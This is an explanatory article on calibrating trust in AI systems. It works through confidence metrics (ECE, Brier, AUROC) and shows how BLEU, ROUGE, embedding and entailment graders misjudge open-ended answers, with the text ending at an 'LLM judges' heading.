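# Why AI trust calibration is hard: open-ended answers, proxy scores and failure outside the tested domain

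## What it means to trust an AI system the right amount

Trust calibration means relying on an AI system as much as its answers deserve. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1980s, first with autopilots and factory controllers and now with chatbots that answer in free text. A small example shows most of the difficulties. A bookkeeper who does not read German pastes a supplier's German contract into a chatbot and asks for the last day on which her firm can cancel. The chatbot answers that she must give written notice by 30 September, three months before the contract year ends, and the screen shows a confidence of 90%. She can accept the answer and put the date in the calendar, check it with a colleague who reads German, or reject it and call the supplier. Checking would take her half a day, and a wrong date could cost the firm another year of fees.

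The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that uses the text so far to assign a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. It writes an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The sentence about 30 September would read just as smoothly if the date were wrong.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that still supplies the field's usual definitions, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or machine, expects it to help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is a behavior. The bookkeeper relies on the chatbot when she enters its date in the calendar. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and the bookkeeper may doubt the chatbot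 but use its date anyway because her colleague is on vacation.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and for a chatbot it means how good its answers are for the purpose at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds trustworthiness, and undertrust (Lee and See wrote "distrust") is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Designers long worried mostly about disuse and tried to raise trust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) argues that this aim is out of date and treats the survey response "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign.

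*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines appropriate trust as a match between how trustworthy a person believes a system is and how trustworthy it actually is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is stricter, and calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The stricter definition seems better because a match can be luck. Suppose the bookkeeper trusts the chatbot exactly as much as it deserves, but only because she likes its polite tone. If the developer then swaps in a weaker model that is just as polite, she will trust it as much as before, which is now more than it deserves.

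Experimenters mostly observe reliance because they can count it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies in which people received advice from an AI system and made the final decision themselves. By the common definitions, people over-rely when they accept a wrong answer and under-rely when they reject a right one. The review argues that trust questionnaires cannot replace this count because people may give high ratings to a system that merely agrees with them.

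One weakness of the count is that it relies on hindsight. If the bookkeeper accepts only answers that have a 95% chance of being right, about one acceptance in twenty will still be counted as over-reliance, although she had no reason to act differently. A fair assessment of her decision has to use the probability that the answer was right, given what she could have known at the time.

### Trust in the system and trust in one answer

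Deciding whether to use the chatbot for contracts is separate from deciding whether to rely on this date. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, similarly distinguished between trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use and trusting a single prediction enough to act on it. One of their examples is a program that sorted newsgroup posts into two classes, Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but they found that individual verdicts depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The 94% was measured correctly, but it was not a good reason to believe the program's verdict on a post from another source.

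Lee and See called a related idea specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it depends on how well the machine performs each function instead of on the machine as a whole, and high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's abilities. A user whose trust is functionally specific might accept the chatbot's translation of a clause but work out the deadline herself.

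### Five steps from a test to a decision

The bookkeeper has to infer whether she should trust the date from how well the chatbot answered other questions, because she can't wait for the deadline to pass to find out. This inference has five steps.

1. A grader decides which answers to a set of test questions are right. The grader may be a formula, a test program, another model or a person, and it has to accept "before October" where the answer key has "by 30 September", which a score that counts shared words may fail to do.
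2. Someone attaches a confidence to each answer: a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the chance that the answer is right.
3. A test sample stands in for real tasks.
4. Somebody carries the result over to new cases.
5. A person reads the new answer and its confidence, and acts. Experiments on users study this step.

The test sample is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers run different systems on the same benchmark to compare their scores. Whether a result carries over to other work depends on the distribution of cases, which is how often each kind turns up. A benchmark might contain nine English contracts for every German one, while the bookkeeper's firm handles mostly German ones. This difference is called a distribution shift.

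Ribeiro and colleagues warned about the third and fourth steps, saying that real data often differ considerably from the test data and that the score may not reflect the product's purpose.

A mistake early in the sequence also makes the later steps wrong. For example, a grader might mark "before October" wrong because the wording differs from the answer key. Measured accuracy is then too low, so the chatbot looks overconfident. If a developer lowers the chatbot's confidence to match, users will learn to doubt correct answers.

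### Measuring the match between confidence and accuracy

Confidence calibration, the narrower idea inside the second step, is agreement between the confidence attached to answers and the share of them that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, calibration is perfect if

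$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test can check calibration at every confidence level $p$, so testers sort the answers into groups (bins) with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system produces points on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

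Suppose the chatbot has answered 100 test questions about contracts, with only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 (overconfident) |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 (underconfident) |

The diagram would have one point below the diagonal and one above it. It would not show that the first point stands for more answers than the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the group sizes into account. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

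$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ groups, $n$ is the number of answers, and acc and conf are a group's accuracy and average confidence. For the chatbot, ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

This number is not fully reliable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE depends on how answers are grouped and that estimates of it are statistically biased. The example shows both problems. If a tester puts all 100 answers in one group, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74, and ECE falls to 0.04, because the overconfidence in one half and the underconfidence in the other partly cancel out. A chatbot whose 0.9 and 0.6 confidence levels were perfectly calibrated would still score about 0.04 on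 a typical test of this size, by chance.

The Brier score needs no groups. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it for rain forecasts, and in its present form it is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) also adds the squared error for "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.) In the example, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is $48 \times 0.01 + 12 \times 0.81 + 26 \times 0.16 + 14 \times 0.36 = 19.4$, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.194.

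Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating a probability other than the one they believed. The squared distance has this property. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the system states a probability of $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. Its slope in $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the score is lowest when $q = p$.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures something else: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that you win, with a tie counting as half a win:

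$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $c$ is the confidence. The chatbot gave 74 right and 26 wrong answers, which makes 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in $48 \times 14 = 672$ of them, and $48 \times 12 + 26 \times 14 = 940$ are ties. AUROC is therefore $(672 + 470)/1924$, or about 0.59, where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. That is weak. For comparison, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, measured 0.886 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, using as confidence the probability that an 8-billion-parameter model gives to its own answer.

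### Calibrated and still uninformative

If the chatbot gives every answer a confidence of 0.74, its average accuracy, then exactly 74% of the answers with that confidence are right. Its calibration on this test is therefore perfect, and its ECE is zero. But the bookkeeper can't use the scores to choose which answers to check, because they are all the same. The table compares this method with other ways of attaching confidence to the same 100 answers.

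| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as before | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 for the same two groups | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for right answers, 0.2 for wrong ones | 0.57 | 0.373 | 1.00 |

The constant 0.74 gets a slightly better Brier score than the original chatbot, because the original's small ability to separate answers does not make up for its miscalibration. Brier warned that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not show that forecasts are useful, because the most useful ones lie near 0 or 1. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, worse than the 0.19 for the actual forecasts.

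The last row has the opposite fault. Its confidences are far too low, but anyone who knew the rule could sort the answers without a mistake.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. This is right for a user who sees one answer with "90%" beside it. For a developer, AUROC may matter more. With a graded sample from the same distribution, she can fix the calibration by remapping the scores, for example from 0.9 to 0.80 and from 0.6 to 0.65. But if every answer has a score of 0.74, no remapping will reveal which answers are wrong.

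In practice, a common fix called temperature scaling can produce something close to the constant system. It divides a model's raw scores by a number before turning them into probabilities. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that methods based on it ended up with high divisors, mostly between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions alike and brought it closer to average accuracy. ECE improved, but AUROC stayed poor. The opposite can also happen. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. It found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made confidence from the models' internal probabilities better at separating right from wrong answers but worse calibrated.

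Lee and See described the same fault in human trust, which has poor "resolution" when large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in how far a person trusts it. A user who treats every chatbot answer with the same mild suspicion may be suspicious to the right degree on average, but she will still enter some wrong dates in the calendar and waste half-days checking correct answers.

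Developers rarely publish figures that would help her. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They attribute this mostly to habit, because calibration measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, and most of the benchmarks in those reports already allow for both. They make an exception for open-ended generation, where many different answers can be valid and researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness.

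## How BLEU and ROUGE score answers, and why they miss meaning

The simplest way to grade an answer is with a formula that measures how many words or word sequences it shares with a reference answer written in advance. Researchers call this a lexical overlap metric. It needs no expert or second model, and it gives the same answer the same score every time. But if the reference answer is "by 30 September", the correct answer "before October" would score zero because they share no words, while the wrong answer "by 30 November" would score two thirds.

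The best-known metrics of this type are BLEU and ROUGE. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a metric for scoring summaries. Neither metric was designed for question answering. Both were meant to reduce the work of human judging. Scoring the summaries in one large annual contest by hand, even on a few simple points, would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

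BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used. Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, say that almost all evaluations of text generators use overlap metrics, although metrics of meaning tracked quality better than BLEU in their own tests on four dialogue datasets. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TABQAWORLD*, tested a system on seven benchmarks of questions and claims about tables. They scored six by accuracy and the seventh, which has free-form answers, by BLEU, the standard choice.

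### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the answer's word sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence of $n$ words is an n-gram. For each length $n$, the precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\bigl(\mathrm{count}_{\text{answer}}(g),\ \mathrm{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\bigr)}{\sum_{g} \mathrm{count}_{\text{answer}}(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the different n-grams in the answer. The minimum in the numerator "clips" the count. Without it, the answer "aspirin aspirin aspirin" would have a perfect single-word precision against any reference that mentions aspirin. With it, only one of the three words counts, and the precision is 1/3. If there are several references, the limit for each n-gram is its highest count in any one of them.

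Precision alone would favor very short answers, since the single word "aspirin" scores 1/1. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which depends on the answer's length $c$ and the reference's length $r$:

$$\mathrm{BP} = \min\bigl(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\bigr)$$

An answer at least as long as the reference loses nothing, and a shorter one loses more the shorter it is.

The final score multiplies this penalty by a weighted geometric mean of the precisions:

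$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\Bigl(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \ln p_n\Bigr)$$

The weights $w_n$ are usually equal, and $N$ is usually 4. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores 0 whatever else it gets right. Papineni and colleagues seldom had this problem because they added up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, but it is a serious problem when scoring a single short answer.

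### ROUGE

ROUGE-N has the same matches in the numerator but divides by the number of n-grams in the reference. That makes it a measure of recall, or how much of the reference turns up in the answer:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\bigl(\mathrm{count}_{\text{answer}}(g),\ \mathrm{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\bigr)}{\sum_{g} \mathrm{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)}$$

ROUGE-L, the version that most often serves to grade answers, does not need a fixed $n$. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For a reference of $m$ words and an answer of $n$ words, recall is $R = \mathrm{LCS}/m$, precision is $P = \mathrm{LCS}/n$, and the score combines them:

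$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

In the summarization contests, organizers set $\beta$ so high that only recall counted. Researchers who grade answers usually set $\beta = 1$, which gives the F1 score, $2\,\mathrm{LCS}/(m+n)$.

Lin illustrated the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one two-word sequence with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5 because it accounts for word order. That is an improvement, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

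### Stop, keep and discontinue

Suppose the reference answer to a medical question is "The patient should stop taking aspirin". One system answers "The patient should keep taking aspirin", and another answers "Discontinue aspirin".

The "keep" answer and the reference each have six words. Their longest common subsequence, "the patient should taking aspirin", has five, so ROUGE-L is $2 \times 5/12 = 0.83$. For BLEU with sequences of up to two words, five of the six single words and three of the five pairs match ("the patient", "patient should" and "taking aspirin"). There is no brevity penalty because the answer and reference are the same length, so BLEU is $\sqrt{5/6 \times 3/5} = 0.71$.

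"Discontinue aspirin" shares only the word "aspirin" with the reference, so its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/6, which gives a ROUGE-L of $2 \times 1/8 = 0.25$. Its BLEU is 0 because its only word pair is not in the reference. The table also includes a third answer, which is wrong because of one extra word.

| Answer | Right? | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | Two-gram BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
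| The patient should keep taking aspirin | no | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| The patient should not stop taking aspirin | no | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Discontinue aspirin | yes | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 |

To mark answers as right or wrong, a tester chooses a threshold and accepts every answer that scores at least that high. A common threshold for ROUGE-L is 0.3, which accepts both dangerous answers and rejects the correct one. Other papers use 0.5 or try a range of values, but any threshold low enough to accept the correct answer, "Discontinue aspirin", also accepts both dangerous ones.

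### Where the errors come from

Both metrics give every word the same weight. In the aspirin reference, the decision depends on "stop", one of its six words. An answer can include the other five and still be wrong, or be right without using them.

An answer loses points for using a synonym because "discontinue" and "stop" are different strings. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) describes METEOR, an overlap metric that can also match word stems and synonyms and so penalizes paraphrases less than BLEU or ROUGE. But matching synonyms would not fix the aspirin example. Even with "discontinue" matched to "stop", the right answer covers two of the reference's six words, and the "keep" answer still covers five.

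Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but barely changes its score. Changing a number can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how many episodes are in a season of a television series. The reference answer is "24 episodes". The model's wrong answer, "23 episodes", gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.5 and passes.

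The most frequent ROUGE error they found comes from answer length. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". Recall is perfect, but only one of the answer's twelve words matches, so the F1 score is $2/13 = 0.15$ and the answer fails. An answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference scores $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.33 for five words and 0.29 for six. With a threshold of 0.3, a system that replies in full sentences will fail nearly every such question, even when its answers are correct.

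### What more reference answers can fix

If the tester adds "Discontinue aspirin" as a second reference answer, the right answer's score rises to 1, while the "keep" answer stays at 0.83. When there are several references, Lin uses the best match, so an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it. Adding references therefore reduces the number of right answers that fail, but it can't make a passing wrong answer fail, and it may raise a wrong answer's score if that answer happens to resemble a new reference.

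The number of references needed also grows quickly. Four ways to say "stop", three names for aspirin and four ways to open the sentence make 48 versions of a single instruction. For an open-ended question, the list may be endless. Janiak and colleagues cite the question "What is one element a topographic map shows?", for which a model's answer of "Elevation" failed because the reference was "Relief". They attribute this to synonyms, but the question asks for one element of many, so "rivers" or "roads" would also have been right. Nobody could write out every acceptable answer to "How should the patient treat her headaches now?"

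Adding references did little to bring ROUGE closer to human scores, even in summarization, the task it was made for. When Lin compared 12 summarization systems from the 2001 contest, the correlation between their average ROUGE-L scores and human scores rose from 0.83 with one reference to 0.86 with three. For very short summaries in the 2003 contest, where each system wrote 624, using several references did not improve the correlation. Averaging over hundreds of texts removes much of the effect of unlucky wording, but this can't be done when scoring a single answer.

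### What *The Illusion of Progress* measured

Janiak and colleagues released their paper in August 2025 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of factual questions: 3,610 Google searches from NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 questions from SQuAD. They asked the models to answer as briefly as possible, either with no examples or with five sample questions and short answers in the prompt.

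The same answers were then graded twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference to decide whether it was correct. Refusals counted as wrong. For Mistral on NQ-Open without sample questions, accuracy was 7.8% under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under the judge.

To find out which grader was closer to the truth, the researchers had people check 200 of these Mistral answers, with three annotators for each. The paper reports only ratios, but just one set of counts for 200 answers fits them. The annotators found 70 answers wrong and 130 right, and the graders compare with them as follows:

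| Grader | Marked wrong | Of these, really wrong | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

In this table, precision is the share of answers a grader marked wrong that were in fact wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that it caught. According to one passage in the paper, ROUGE's precision is high, but that contradicts this table and the paper's abstract. The last column matches Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

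ROUGE rejected 100 of the 130 right answers, and the judge rejected 24. Each accepted only 3 of the 70 wrong ones. So wrong answers that copy most of the reference, as in the aspirin example, were rare in this sample, probably because reference answers to factual questions are often just a name or a date, which gives a wrong answer less to copy than a longer reference would.

The researchers deliberately picked many answers on which the two graders disagreed, because they wanted to study how ROUGE fails, so these precisions are not general error rates. By the counts above, the graders must have disagreed on at least 76 of the 200 answers, which is very likely more than in a random sample. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they cover every question in the dataset, but they show only that the graders differ, not which one is right.

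### How a bad grader distorts the ranking of error detectors

The paper mainly studies how these errors affect error detectors, which score how likely each answer is to be wrong without seeing the reference answer. Researchers compare detectors by AUROC, which measures how well each one separates right answers from wrong ones. To calculate it, they need a grader to label each answer right or wrong, and many papers have used ROUGE for that.

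Janiak and colleagues calculated AUROC twice for each detector, once with each grader's labels. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable the model found the words of its own answer. Semantic entropy measures how far several sampled answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internal activations. The figures are for Mistral on NQ-Open without sample questions:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, LLM judge labels |
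|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The researchers report in the abstract that performance dropped by up to 45.9%, which refers to the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's. They divided the difference of 0.268 by the lower figure. Measured against the starting figure, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage conveys the loss very well, because guessing would score an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over that level fell from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

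For a developer, the change in the detectors' ranking may matter more than the size of the drop. Semantic entropy is the worst detector in the table with ROUGE labels and the best with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues were nearly misled by ROUGE themselves when they adapted eRank as a new detector. It looked promising until they stopped relying on ROUGE.

Their conclusion that performance fell steeply for every method is too strong. Perplexity's AUROC for Llama on NQ-Open fell only from 0.709 to 0.700. Averaged over the three datasets, three of the six published or adapted detectors did slightly better on Llama's answers with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's. The judge also makes errors, as its 24 mistaken rejections show. The models are small and date from 2024. ROUGE is still a poor grader of Mistral's answers, but the size of the distortion clearly depends on the model and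 how it words its answers.

### Answer length as an error detector

In the first row of the table, a simple word count beat every other method. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They proved that random grading errors, unrelated to a detector's scores, only pull AUROC toward 0.5 and don't favor any detector. But if the grader and the detector share a bias, that detector's AUROC is systematically wrong.

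Grading that penalizes long answers can greatly inflate a detector's measured AUROC. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. A detector that rates short answers as more likely to be right than long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. If a grader rejects every long answer, as ROUGE tends to do, and makes no other mistakes, it marks the 25 short right answers as right and the other 75 as wrong. The detector ranks 50 of those 75 below the answers marked right, because they are long, and ties the other 25 with them, because they are short. The measured AUROC is therefore $50/75 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 25/75 = 0.83$.

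Many real detectors depend on length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its words' probabilities, each below 1, so longer answers look less certain. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. On NQ-Open, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

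Wrong answers still tended to be longer when the prompt included sample questions and the judge labeled the answers, so the grader does not fully explain the link between length and error. The average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral over the three datasets, better than Eigenscore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635) but worse than semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, it reached 0.721, behind perplexity at 0.784. The researchers suggest that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, or that a first error leads to more, but they tested neither explanation.

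Santilli and colleagues found answer length less informative. They compared eight detectors on four datasets and four models, using seven different graders. Length did well when the grader was a lexical overlap metric but came last when the graders were LLM judges. Together, the two studies suggest that length carries some information about errors, and that how much depends on the models and questions. Length is easy to measure, so a new detector that can't beat it under a sound grader is not worth the added complexity.

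Santilli and colleagues also looked for a better way to use word overlap. LLM judges best matched human verdicts on 450 answers, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in order. This rule correctly accepts the long sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* and rejects "keep taking aspirin". But it wrongly rejects "Discontinue aspirin" and accepts "should not stop taking aspirin", and a model can exploit it by listing several answers, since only one has to match the reference.

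### Where word overlap still works

Lin tested whether systems with higher average ROUGE scores also had higher average scores from human judges, who rated how much of a human-written summary each system's summary covered. Comparing systems by their average scores is much easier than grading one answer. For summaries of single articles in 2002, with 295 summaries per system, the correlation was 0.99 for ROUGE-L. For 100-word summaries of several articles in 2001, with only 29 per system, it was between 0.49 and 0.56. Lin suspected that the small samples partly explained the lower correlation.

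Averaging over many texts may also explain a recent success for BLEU. *BLEUBERI* (2025) compared it with reward models, models trained to predict which answers people prefer, on general requests to a chatbot. Given high-quality reference answers, BLEU agreed with human preferences about as well as strong reward models did. On four benchmarks, models trained with BLEU as their reward were competitive with models trained the usual way, and human raters found their answers about equally good. These results concern preferences between whole responses, not the truth of individual statements. BLEU would miss a single "not" that makes a statement false, but a response that resembles a good reference in vocabulary and content is probably still better overall than one that doesn't.

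Overlap also works better when there are few ways to word the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* gave the models five sample questions with answers such as "Paris" and "100", which led them to answer in the same style. With these samples, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% by ROUGE and 29.2% by the LLM judge. Across the three datasets, when one of Llama's answers that the judge labeled right was randomly paired with one it labeled wrong, the right answer had the higher ROUGE score about 92% of the time.

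A third use is to compare two versions of one system. If both write in the same style, ROUGE will underrate both by a similar amount, and the difference between their scores may still be informative. The comparison fails when the change between versions affects style. After Janiak and colleagues added the sample questions to Mistral's prompt, its accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8% to 20.9% by ROUGE but fell from 39.0% to 35.8% by the judge's count.

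## Grading answers by meaning

"Discontinue aspirin" and "The patient should stop taking aspirin" are semantically equivalent, which means they have the same meaning in different words. Several kinds of grader try to detect this equivalence directly instead of counting shared words. They accept many right answers that ROUGE rejects, but each makes its own errors, which distort any calibration measure based on its grades.

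### Comparing vectors

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The grader takes the answer's vector $a$ and the reference's vector $r$ and computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, r) = \frac{a \cdot r}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Swapping in a synonym lowers the score only a little, because words like "discontinue" and "stop" have similar vectors. The metric typically fails when two answers share a topic but differ in meaning. "Keep taking aspirin" and "stop taking aspirin" concern the same drug and decision, so their vectors can be close although the advice is opposite. Santilli and colleagues found that how well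 an embedding metric agreed with people depended heavily on the threshold for passing an answer, and that the best threshold differed between tasks.

BERTScore, which dates from 2019, compares texts word by word. A language model gives each word or piece of a word a vector that depends on the words around it. The grader matches each of the answer's $n$ vectors $a_i$ with the most similar of the reference's $m$ vectors $r_j$, and averages the similarities to get precision. Recall does the same from the reference's side:

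$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(a_i, r_j) \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \cos(a_i, r_j)$$

This handles synonyms, but a wrong "keep" still lowers an answer's score only slightly, as it does with ROUGE. The raw scores are also hard to interpret because even unrelated English sentences score high.

### What RECOM found

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) tested such metrics in *RECOM* on questions with no single right answer. They collected questions posted on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in September 2025 and had five small open models (7 to 10 billion parameters) answer each in under 50 words. They dropped every question that any model declined to answer, which left 11,528. They then scored each answer against all the direct replies people had posted, typically 14 per question. To get a baseline score for irrelevant answers, they paired each question with a model's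 answer to a different question and repeated the scoring.

A good metric should score real answers well above mismatched ones and separate better models from worse ones. The researchers measured both differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

Cosine similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones well. The five models averaged between 28.6% and 29.2%, against 4.7% for mismatched answers, a d of about 2. But the d between any two models was below 0.1. BERTScore precision separated real from mismatched answers less well, with a d of about 0.8. Mismatched answers scored 83.5%, so the models' raw averages of 85% to 87% are less impressive than they look. BERTScore precision did seem to rank the models, with a d of up to 0.63 between them.

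That ranking ran almost exactly from the model with the shortest answers (12 words on average) to those with the longest (about 33). A short answer can closely match some short reply, which raises its precision. The researchers fitted a line predicting score from word count and subtracted the prediction from each score. The largest difference between models then fell from 0.63 to 0.09. For MoverScore, a related metric, the same step reduced it only from 0.37 to 0.34.

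Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics does both jobs well, and that the metrics are at fault. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. Nobody rated the answers by hand, and three LLM judges also found little difference between the five models, so the models may be about equally good. If the better models wrote shorter answers, subtracting the effect of length would also remove a real difference in quality. The floor is also an easy test to pass. An answer to some other question is usually off topic, so a d of 2 shows that cosine similarity can recognize the topic, but not that it can detect a wrong answer on the same topic, such as "Keep taking aspirin."

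### Entailment models

An entailment model can distinguish "keep" from "stop". It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns probabilities to three relations: entailment (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradiction, and neutral (neither). Two texts are equivalent if each entails the other.

Requiring entailment in both directions rejects correct answers that add information. "Stop taking aspirin and call your doctor" entails the reference, but the reference doesn't entail it because it doesn't mention a doctor. A tester can require only that the answer entail the reference, but then wrong answers such as "Stop taking aspirin and take twice as much ibuprofen" also pass.

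Open-ended questions are harder to grade because a right answer may neither entail nor contradict the reference. When Krishnappa and colleagues compared each sentence of an answer with each human reply, their entailment model called 60% to 76% of the pairs neutral. It found entailment in only 2% to 4%, though that was still well above the 0.5% for mismatched answers. The contradiction verdicts were nearly useless. The model found contradictions in 22% of the pairs with real answers from Mistral 7B and in 24% of the mismatched pairs, even though texts about different subjects can hardly contradict each other.

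The approach works much better on factual questions with one reference answer. Santilli and colleagues tested AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another. It was among the graders closest to human judgments, and its scores did not depend on answer length.

### LLM judges

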